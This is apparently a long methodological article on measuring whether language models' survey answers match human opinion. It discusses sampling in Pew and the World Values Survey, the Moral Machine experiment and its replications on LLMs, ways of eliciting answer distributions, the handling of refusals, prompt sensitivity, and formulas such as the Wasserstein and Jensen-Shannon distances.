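| Online crowd panels | People who have signed up for paid tasks | People who are offline or don't want such work | Whenever the researcher runs the study |

Pew recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, so people can't volunteer, and it weights the panel's answers to match the adult population. The weighting uses figures on party loyalties and religion, which the census does not record, so Pew gets them from a separate annual survey. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026) describes how SSRS drew addresses for this survey from the Postal Service's list and let people answer on paper, online or by telephone. Offering paper and telephone brings in people who would not answer an online survey. The panel is probably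 the best evidence of American opinion among these sources, but it has no information about people in other countries.

Pew's international survey covers fewer countries than the WVS, but its answers are several years newer. Its interview methods vary by country. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) lists telephone, face-to-face and online interviews, while Pew's *India and Pakistan* (2026) uses only face-to-face interviews. Many questions concern current politics, such as whether people trust Donald Trump or Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs. Opinions of leaders can change within months, so a model trained on older text may get a low match score because its information is out of date, even if its general outlook is close to that of the respondents.

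The WVS asks about more lasting matters, such as religion, family and work, which is one reason so many studies of language models use it. But "WVS wave 7" can refer to different sets of countries. The 2022 data release has 64 countries and territories, while Liu and colleagues list 66. The two additions are Uzbekistan and India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. Respondents also answered at different times. New Zealanders answered between April and September 2019, before the pandemic, but teams in some other countries were still collecting answers in 2022.

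The WVS grew out of the European Values Study, and the two projects, which have the same rules for sample size, have published a joint EVS/WVS file for 2017 to 2021. Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks as a substitute for Poles when they tested a Polish model. The merged file includes Poland, so a researcher who uses it doesn't need a substitute, but has to give up questions that appeared in only one of the two surveys.

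Crowd panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk let researchers ask questions that no general survey has asked, such as how a chatbot should respond to a question about abortion. Researchers can set quotas so that, for example, half of the participants are women or a fifth are over 60. But people choose to join, so nobody knows what chance each person had of taking part, and the margin of error calculated above doesn't strictly apply. A 65-year-old who does paid tasks online may be unlike most 65-year-olds. The problem is probably worse in poorer countries, where people who join an English-language panel are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population.

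### Which questions count

A match score usually averages over many questions, so it depends on which questions the researcher includes. Wave 7 of the WVS has 259. Liu and colleagues went through them by hand and kept 144, removing questions that

- do not ask for one choice from a list, such as those in which people pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home
- depend on experience, such as those about what happened to the respondent's family in the last 12 months
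- change their wording from country to country, such as the one on confidence in "churches", which interviewers replace with a local term
- have a correct answer, such as which country is not a permanent member of the UN Security Council
- assume a nationality, such as how risky it is to take a bribe "in this country".

These reasons are sensible, but they are about what one can reasonably ask a model rather than what matters to people. For example, the filter removes the question about confidence in religious institutions, which in many countries is a large part of what people mean by "values". Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues kept that question and used it as one of their measures of trust.

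The mix of questions can change a model's average score. Suppose a model scores 0.9 against a country on questions about work and politics, and 0.6 on questions about religion and family. With 100 questions of the first kind and 44 of the second, the average is 0.81. With those numbers reversed, it is 0.69, although neither the model nor the country has changed. It therefore helps if researchers report scores by topic as well as overall.

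Comparisons over time reduce the set of questions further. Liu and colleagues found only 75 suitable questions that appeared in all of waves 5, 6 and 7, and adding wave 4 would have left 48. Missing answers also reduce the set. In the WVS file that Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues used, Egypt has no valid answers to the questions on confidence in the police, the courts and the government. To keep the countries comparable, the researchers dropped these three questions for all 16. Including authoritarian countries in a comparison can easily mean losing the questions that people there are least free to answer.

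The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map uses a much smaller set of questions. A country's position between traditional and secular values depends on five items: how important God is to its people, whether they think abortion is justifiable, how proud they are of their nationality, whether they want more respect for authority, and whether they think children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. Its position between survival and self-expression values depends on how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether they think homosexuality is justifiable, whether they sign petitions, and whether they put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government.

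The political scientists who designed the map chose these items because they correlate with many other attitudes across countries. These correlations may not hold within a language model. Preference training might make a model tolerant of homosexuality without affecting what it writes about free speech. None of the ten items concerns immigration, inequality or the environment, so a model could have exactly the same position on the map as Sweden and disagree with most Swedes about all three. Liu and colleagues also removed the WVS questions behind the map's item on what children should learn, so their remaining 144 questions aren't enough to place a model on the map.

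### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom a self-driving car should spare, had a far larger sample than any of these surveys but no defined population. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers opened the website in June 2016 and later offered it in ten languages. Visitors could share a summary of their choices on social media, which helped the site spread.

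In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses which of two groups will die. A session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six contrasts, twice each: people or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The remaining dilemma was random. The program also varied three other features, for a total of nine: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

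For each feature, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, it is

AMCE = Pr(spared | young) − Pr(spared | old)

where Pr is the probability that visitors spare a character, averaged over all the combinations of the other features. The program varied those features at random, so on average they do not favour the young or the old, and the researchers didn't need to assume anything about how people weigh them. An AMCE of 0 means no preference, 1 means that visitors always spare the young, and −1 that they always spare the old. The result for age was 0.49. When a dilemma sets the young against the old, this corresponds to sparing the young about three times in four.

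The preferences for sparing people over pets and for sparing more lives were also strong, while those for sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers were only about 0.1. Visitors also favoured executives over homeless people. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Its guidelines were the first official ones on the subject, and they conflict directly with one of the strongest preferences in the experiment.

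With so many decisions, the estimates are extremely precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age. But a large sample reduces only random error, not the bias from who chooses to take part. Suppose 60 percent of the world's adults would spare a child, but 75 percent of the people drawn to a website about self-driving cars would. Samples of 100 and a million visitors would both give estimates of about 75 percent, with margins of error of 8.5 points and less than 0.1 points. Both estimates would be about 15 points too high, and the larger sample's tiny margin would make the error harder to suspect. A random sample of 1,200 of the world's adults would be much more accurate than either.

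About a fifth of the visitors, 492,921 people, filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves. They were mostly men, mostly in their twenties and thirties, and mostly college-educated. Awad and colleagues compared the answers of different groups and found that age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference and never reversed a preference. They also reweighted the answers to fit countries' populations better. These checks are reassuring about the traits they cover. But everyone in the comparisons had chosen to play, so the checks can't show how people who lack internet access, or who find the game distasteful, would answer.

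Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and that policymakers should not treat its responses as conclusive. They suggest that it resembles the internet-connected, technically minded people most likely to buy driverless cars early. A car manufacturer might reasonably start with those people, but they don't represent humanity as a whole.

The researchers also compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They put each country's nine AMCEs on a common scale and used a program to group countries with similar values, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker in the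 Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for people over pets, and stronger preferences for women and fit people.

These clusters roughly follow the Inglehart-Welzel map, and people in countries culturally closer to the United States in WVS data also tended to answer the Moral Machine more like Americans (rank correlation 0.49). Pure noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern. A similar kind of person probably visited the site in many countries, so the differences between countries may be more trustworthy than each country's absolute results.

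### Language models in the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text and gave up to 50,000 of them to each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2. He calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured their Euclidean distance from the human ones:

d = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

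where m is the model's AMCE for a feature and h is the human one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the human answers and PaLM 2 was furthest away, partly because it had a slight preference for saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain such choices, it often replied that fewer people would die, which was false. Its AMCE may therefore reflect poor reading or counting more than a moral view.

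A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models. The closest was a version of GPT-4, at a distance of 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than ten billion parameters also had a median of 0.9, so size seems to matter more than whether a model is open or proprietary. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 was at 0.8, and its successor, Llama 3.1, was at 1.6.

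Random choice gives a baseline for interpreting these distances. A model that chose at random in every dilemma would have an AMCE of 0 for every feature, so its distance from the human answers would be the square root of the sum of the squared human AMCEs. This is between 1.1 and 1.2, using the rounded human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto report. The typical open model was therefore about as far from the human answers as a model choosing at random, and two small Gemma 2 models were much further away, at about 2.0.

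Many models also had stronger preferences than people. GPT-4 almost always saved people over pets, with an AMCE above 0.9, while the human value was about 0.6. Both papers interpret such results as a sign that models are more rigid than people. Some of the difference may come from comparing one decision-maker with a crowd. If 80 percent of people always saved humans and 20 percent always saved pets, the crowd's AMCE would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, even though every person in it was completely rigid. Researchers would have to compare GPT-4 with individuals to find out whether it is more rigid than people.

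Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, tested whether models answer differently in different languages. They generated 6,500 dilemmas with the Moral Machine's own code and presented them in the site's ten languages. They excluded five of the twelve models for refusing or failing to follow the instructions too often. The remaining seven also failed more in some languages than in others, so the results for Arabic are based on fewer answers than those for English.

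Vida and colleagues measured closeness by the root mean squared error, which for nine features is the Euclidean distance divided by 3. The best model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, had an error of 0.299, equivalent to a distance of 0.9. Three models that answered more or less at random had errors of 0.32 to 0.34, and GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 did slightly worse. The models' preferences changed with the language, but no model reproduced the three human clusters.

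The larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had the worst error, 0.672. It tended to save pets over people and smaller groups over larger ones. Its error corresponds to a distance of about 2.0, but bin Ahmad and Takemoto found 0.7 for Llama 3 of the same size. Vida and colleagues noticed that their GPT-3.5 results also conflicted with Takemoto's earlier ones. They suspect the prompt, since Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", while they told the model only that it was a self-driving car and had to choose a scenario. A model could also have misread their instruction and picked the group to save instead of the outcome it preferred, which would reverse its apparent preferences. They did not test either explanation, and until someone does, neither distance is good evidence of what Llama 3 "values".

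### What the global average hides

Takemoto, and later bin Ahmad and Takemoto, compared every model with the worldwide AMCEs, and both papers list this as a limitation. The worldwide figures pool the decisions of all visitors, so places where the site was popular count for more. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, and the country with the most respondents supplied nearly a fifth of all visitors to the site. People who played many sessions also contributed more decisions than people who played one.

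The average may not describe any of the clusters. Suppose the AMCE for sparing the young is 0.3 in Eastern countries, 0.5 in Western ones and 0.7 in Southern ones, and the pooled figure is 0.5. A model with an AMCE of 0.5 appears to match humanity perfectly on age, though it matches only the West. A model with an AMCE of 0.3 appears to be off by 0.2, though it matches Eastern respondents exactly. Developers who chose the model closer to the global average would pick the Western one and might believe they had been neutral.

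Vida and colleagues used languages to represent the clusters, but language is a poor substitute for population. They assigned each language to the cluster that contained most of the countries where it is official. Spanish is the only language representing the Southern cluster, although Spain is in the Western one, and French is assigned to the Western cluster even though France is in the Southern one. A model's Spanish answers resembled its answers in Western languages. This may mean that the model failed to reflect Latin American views, or that it learned much of its Spanish from text written in Spain, as the researchers suggest.

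A single distance also doesn't show which human preferences a model lacks. Claude 3 Opus had a distance of 1.2, no closer to the human average than flipping a coin, partly because it tended to spare people of low status and the unfit, while human visitors tended to spare the rich and the athletic. Training it to value executives above homeless people would have brought it closer to that average. Awad and colleagues published their data, so researchers could instead report a model's distance from each cluster, or from each of the 130 countries, and show the nine preferences separately.

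## Getting answers from the model

Differently worded instructions may have caused the conflicting Moral Machine results for Llama 3, and wording can also change the results of surveys of models. Researchers have to construct a model's opinion distribution from its outputs because the model does not store one they can look up. They usually do this by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, by asking the same question many times, or by asking the model to state percentages.

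### Letters, samples and percentages

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To use these probabilities, a researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and records the probability of each letter. Other tokens also get some probability, so the researcher divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If A has 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, the distribution is 60, 30 and 10 percent. This distribution describes how the model would answer if it had to reply immediately with one of the letters.

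The letters that label the options can affect a model's answer. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. All the models tended to choose A whatever it stood for, and the smaller ones did so most strongly. GPT-2 could have seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population, depending on the order of the options in the question about sex. When the researchers averaged over different orders, models that had only been pretrained gave every option nearly the same probability. Most of the apparent differences between those models had come from the order of the options.

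Repeated sampling needs only the model's replies, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each token. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example above would choose A, B and C about 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. At 0.7 the shares would be 69, 26 and 5 percent, and at 0 it would always choose A. A researcher who asks 100 times at a temperature of 0 may therefore get 100 identical answers even when the model's probabilities are spread over several options.

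The number of samples matters too. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version that takes five samples at a temperature of 0.7. If an option has a 10 percent chance of appearing in each sample, all five will miss it 59 percent of the time. With 100 samples, the margin of error is still almost 10 points, as it is for 100 survey respondents.

More samples don't help if the model nearly always gives the same answer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking a model 300 times for one travel destination produced only two different destinations, while asking it once for a whole distribution produced 35. The example is about travel, not values, but it shows how much the results of two methods can differ for the same model.

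*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared letter probabilities with two other methods. In one, the model wrote 30 answers in a single reply. In the other, it stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The researchers asked about groups such as Democrats and Republicans, and measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the group's.

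| | Letter probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Giving every option an equal share requires no knowledge of the group and would have scored 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities did. They were too concentrated on one or two options. Ignorance of the group doesn't fully explain this, because the same thing happened when Meister and colleagues told models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked for a flip. The letter probabilities were far from the stated odds, while the other two methods came much closer.

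### What stated percentages measure

Going by these results, stated percentages are probably the best way to predict a group's answers, but a model's estimate of a group's opinion isn't evidence of the model's own opinion. A Green voter may know that 12 percent of her neighbours vote Green without being 12 percent Green herself. Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate the groups' answers, and GPT-4 did somewhat better than the workers, whose estimates of Republican opinion wouldn't be taken for their own views.

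Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested how often the option to which a model gives the highest percentage is also the option whose letter it is most likely to output when asked to choose. They put World Values Survey questions to three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. The two options differed on 32 to 44 percent of questions when the prompt named no group, and on 37 percent on average when it named a country.

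When a country was named, the stated percentages had match scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. But the two methods' top answers were about equally close to the top human answer. The stated percentages therefore scored higher mostly because they were spread more widely across the answers, as human responses are.

In their earlier study of 66 countries and regions, Liu and colleagues treated the percentages that models stated as the models' opinion distributions. A model may have scored high in that study because it could predict a country's opinions accurately, rather than because its own answers matched them. Stated percentages are useful for testing whether a model can predict Kenyan opinion, but not for finding out what answers it gives a user who hasn't mentioned Kenya.

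*Speak vs. Know* treats letter probabilities as the model's behaviour, which is only partly right, since few users ask for a single letter. The paper proposes a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the model's stated percentages. Across six models, the average had the same top answer as the letters 95.6 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for stated percentages alone, but was about five points further from human opinion. The average may be useful for simulating a survey, but reporting the two distributions separately describes a model more clearly.

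### Prompts that choose a population

A prompt can also turn a question about the model into a question about other people. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study of the cultural map, every prompt began by giving the model one of ten identities. Nine were a human being, a person or an individual, each described as "average", as "typical" or with neither word, and the tenth was "a world citizen".

These descriptions are not neutral. A model that took "You are an average human being" literally would predict how the world's population would answer, and it could do so accurately without revealing anything about its default answers. "World citizen" suggests someone with a cosmopolitan outlook, who probably differs from the average human being on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged over all ten to find each model's position, so their baseline mixes several imagined respondents, and every prompt in it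 gives the model an identity.

Other studies have the same problem. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, call their condition without a country "generic". Their sample prompt for it contains only the question, but their method also averages over identities such as a typical person and a world citizen. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, told Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. This is a poor prediction of a typical human's answers, since most people live outside Catholic Europe. It also doesn't measure the model's default answers, because the prompt told the model to answer as someone else.

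Researchers may add an identity because many survey questions, such as the one on national pride, make little sense without one. A model with no assigned identity may well reply that it has no nationality, which is its default answer even though it doesn't fit on the scale. Naming a country is a more open way to choose a population, and a later section covers how well it works.

### Refusals and "don't know"

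Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times whether abortion can be justified, and gets 30 yes answers, 10 no answers and 60 refusals. In the reference population, 45 percent say yes, 45 percent say no and 10 percent don't know. The score is 1 minus the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population's distribution.

| Treatment of non-answers | Model | Population | Match score |
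|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75 yes, 25 no | 50 yes, 50 no | 0.75 |
| Kept as a third option | 30 yes, 10 no, 60 neither | 45 yes, 45 no, 10 neither | 0.50 |

The higher score describes a model that always takes sides, which this one rarely does. The lower score is also flawed, because it counts a refusal as a "don't know". A person who doesn't know may have no opinion, while a model that refuses has probably learned in training to avoid the subject. Many users may prefer a model that avoids it. It is therefore best to calculate the score both ways and report the refusal rate alongside.

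Letter probabilities can hide refusals. If a model gives A a probability of 0.006 and B 0.004, and nearly all the rest goes to words that begin a refusal, the usual calculation still rescales these to 60 and 40 percent. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a variant that forces an answer by restricting the model to the listed options. It also notes that a model may start with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the first token may not match the answer the model would write. Researchers can detect both problems by reporting the letters' total probability before rescaling.

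Refusals also tend to affect the questions that matter most for comparing cultures. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts. AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, gave none about national pride. Neither model could be placed on the map without those items. As an illustration, the researchers filled AceGPT's gap with the midpoint of the scale, which placed it near East Asian and Eastern European countries and far from any Arab country. They don't endorse that position, since it depends on an answer the model never gave.

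Dropping the unanswered questions would have kept both models in the comparison, but only on the easier questions. A model that doesn't answer questions about abortion and homosexuality could get a high score for its answers about work and trust. Researchers also need to distinguish refusals from replies their software can't read. Nguyen and Ahmad's counts combine the two, so a reply such as "somewhere around 7 or 8" could have counted as a refusal.

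### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know whether a model's position on the map is stable enough to interpret. They gave 12 models the ten survey items behind it. The 30 prompts combined the ten identities with three tones: neutral, friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and combative ("Answer the following survey question directly and decisively"). For each model and item, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

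NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers vary around their average. σ_seed is the variation when the same prompt is run ten times, σ_prompt is the variation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the variation between the 12 models' average answers to the item. For example, when Phi3-Mini rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, the three values were 1.40, 1.51 and 2.16, so the ratio was (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16 = 1.35. A ratio above 1 means the model's variation across runs and prompts, added together, is larger than the variation between models.

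Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117 pairs and above 2 in 14 of them.

| Model | Parameters | Median ratio | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | not given | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not given | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
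| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | 7 billion | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2 billion | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 6 billion | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Changing only the tone of the prompts moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, the same distance that separated GPT-4o from Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral prompts. Tone can therefore affect a model's position as much as the choice of developer. Still, under neutral prompts, all ten models that had a position were in the self-expression half of the map, as earlier studies had found for OpenAI's models. The evidence for a general Western lean is therefore stronger than the evidence for any model's exact coordinates.

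The ratio is flawed as a test because its "signal" is the spread between models, which depends on which models are in the study and may have nothing to do with culture. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.5 points and the spread between models is 1 point, for a ratio of 0.5. If the researchers drop the two most unusual models and the spread falls to 0.4, the ratio rises to 1.25, although the model hasn't changed. To find out which country a model resembles, researchers need to compare the variation in its answers with the differences between countries, which could be much larger or smaller than the spread between models.

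Nguyen and Ahmad also add the two kinds of noise, which they describe as a cautious upper bound. If the two are independent, they would usually be combined as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²). Phi3-Mini's ratio on homosexuality then falls from 1.35 to 0.95. Recalculating all the pairs this way from the published figures still leaves about 37 of 117, nearly a third, above 1, but it shows that the headline figure depends heavily on the formula. Some of the prompt noise may not be noise, since a model that answers differently as "an average person" and "a world citizen" may have understood the instruction.

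Nine of the 12 models have eight billion parameters or fewer. The three commercial models had ratios above 1 on 9 of 30 pairs, compared with 40 of 87 for the small ones. But the researchers did not fully observe the commercial models' sampling noise. They recorded none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran at deterministic settings because Anthropic's interface has no seed, the number that makes a random run repeatable. Repeated calls with more randomness would have shown some variation even without a seed, so Claude's ratios are probably too low. The OpenAI models ran at their default temperatures throughout, so the differences between prompts include sampling noise. Their ratios may count some of that noise twice, so GPT-4o's may be too high.

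A low ratio doesn't guarantee stable answers. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of 0.57, but 25 of the other 29 prompts produced an answer different from the first prompt's answer. The ratio was still low because the models differed so much on this item that Claude's changes were small by comparison. Stable answers aren't necessarily meaningful either, since a model that chose 5 for every question would have no noise.

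### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already used a better benchmark, the differences between countries. They gave 180 survey questions to five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the change in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore make a model's answers seem closer to a different country's.

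The researchers call this a failure of stability. They also found it in a less direct test, where models judged pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also tested extrapolability, meaning whether agreement with a culture on some matters predicts agreement on others. They grouped countries by their scores on one or two of the six dimensions and compared the result with groups based on all six. The match was little better than chance for both human data and the models' answers, which is a reason for caution about short questionnaires in general.

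Steerability is whether prompts can make a model answer like people from a given culture. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the countries' answers as those were from one another. With prompts that a program had optimised, the ratio was still 1.9. These ratios probably overstate how badly steering failed, because a country's average answer lies between the options and tends towards the middle, while a model that chooses one option per question gives a whole number. Even a model that always chose a country's most common answer could be some distance from its average.

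### Forced choices and open answers

A list of options can create a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two outcomes and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included that option.

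This doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no such bias. It may have learned that equality is the acceptable answer but still favour some countries when it has to allocate scarce medicine. However, a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a tiny one, and a study that offers no neutral option shouldn't report that the model rejected neutrality.

Earlier studies raised doubts about multiple choice. According to Khan and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that small changes in phrasing could matter more than the differences between preferences. Meister and colleagues cite other work from 2024 in which models expressed different opinions in open-ended text than in multiple-choice answers. Meister and colleagues still used multiple choice because open answers bring other difficulties: models often refuse controversial requests, nobody knows exactly how users raise such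 topics, and someone has to classify the replies.

More recent studies have used open-ended answers anyway. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes giving models more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which two values conflict, and scoring each response from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). In one scenario about pricing, Claude Opus 4's response favoured fairness between customers, while GPT-4.1's emphasised profit. Responses can include explanations, qualifications or refusals, but the researchers still choose the scenarios, and there are no human answers to compare with the scores.

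### Studying real conversations

Researchers can avoid invented questions by studying what a model writes to its users. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and 20 languages.

Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty, encouragement and brevity, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then reduced these values to four axes, based on which ones tended to appear together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (getting the task done). They controlled for the topic, the task and the values the user expressed. Otherwise, Claude could look warmer in Hindi, for example, just because Hindi speakers wanted more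 emotional support.

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Opus 4.7 was more cautious than the average conversation by 0.24 standard deviations, while Sonnet 4.6 was more deferential by 0.14. These differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also reports that the four axes capture only about 15 percent of the variation left after the controls.

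The advantage of this method is that it measures the responses users actually receive. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan in Hindi may get a kinder assessment than someone who asks in Russian, a difference no survey question would have revealed. But the study can't replace a match score, because it has no human reference population and its axes describe Claude's manner more than its views on abortion or democracy. The people who write to Claude in Hindi also aren't a representative sample of Indians.

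Using Claude to judge Claude also carries a risk. If it detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, the labels would differ even if the conversations were equally warm. Outside researchers can't easily check this because the conversations are private, but they could give models from several companies the same realistic requests in different languages and have native speakers rate the replies.

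### Checks to run and report

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before they collect answers, as many social scientists do, so that they can't choose the prompt that gives the most striking result. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest excluding items with a ratio above 1, but this would remove different items for different models, and they would no longer be answering the same survey. It is better to keep every item and show how uncertain it is. A study of a model's default should at least do the following:

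- Give the exact prompts, the model version, the date and the temperature. Include a prompt that assigns no identity, and report "average person" prompts separately.
- Put the options in several orders, including the reverse, and average the results.
- Ask each question at least 100 times at the temperature users normally get, or report the letter probabilities and how much probability the letters had before rescaling.
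- Label stated percentages as the model's estimate of what people think.
- Repeat the survey with a few rewordings and another tone. If the score changes by more than the gap between two countries, don't claim that the model is closer to one of them.
- Count refusals, "don't know" and unreadable replies separately for each question, and calculate the score with and without them.
- Offer a neutral option where one makes sense, and compare a sample of the answers with what the model writes when it has no list to choose from.

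## Computing the match

Researchers use several formulas to turn a model's opinion distribution and a population's into one number, and these formulas can score the same answers quite differently. The table gives made-up answers from two models and from people in two countries to a question about how much they trust the courts. The second model's answers are spread evenly, as they might be for a model with no view of the courts.

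| | 1: not at all | 2: not much | 3: a fair amount | 4: a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Country B | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| First model | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Even-spread model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

### Counting steps along the scale

Santurkar and colleagues based their score on the Wasserstein distance, and many later studies have done the same. If each answer were a person standing on one of the four options, the distance would be the smallest average number of steps they would have to take to turn one distribution into the other. With F(k) as the share of answers at option k or below, and N as the number of options, the formulas are

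W = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + … + |F₁(N−1) − F₂(N−1)|

match score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The longest possible move is N − 1 steps, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

In Country A, 10 percent of people choose option 1, 30 percent choose option 1 or 2, and 70 percent choose one of the first three. The first model's figures are 5, 20 and 70 percent. The gaps are 5, 10 and 0 points, which add up to 0.15 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95. Country B's figures are 50, 80 and 95 percent, so its gaps from the model are 45, 60 and 25 points, and the score is 0.57. The score between the two countries is 0.62.

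The formula treats every step as equal, although moving from "not at all" to "not much" may be a bigger change of mind than moving from "a fair amount" to "a great deal". It also has no set value for answers off the scale. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out and compared them separately. If the last option was a hedge such as "neither", they gave it the average value of the other options, which would be 2.5 here.

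The Wasserstein distance can also be just the difference between two averages. The average answer is 2.90 in Country A and 3.05 for the first model, and the difference, 0.15, is the distance calculated above. This happens whenever one distribution's running total never falls below the other's, which is true of every comparison with a country here. The distance reflects a difference in spread only when the running totals cross. For example, if half of a population chose option 1 and half chose option 4, a model that split its answers evenly between options 2 and 3 would have the same average but a score of only 0.67.

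### Measures that ignore the order

Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. It compares each distribution, p and q, with the average of the two, m:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

match score = 1 − √JSD

JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance, often under the same abbreviation. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. The first model scores 0.44 against Country B with base 2, but would score 0.53 with natural logarithms.

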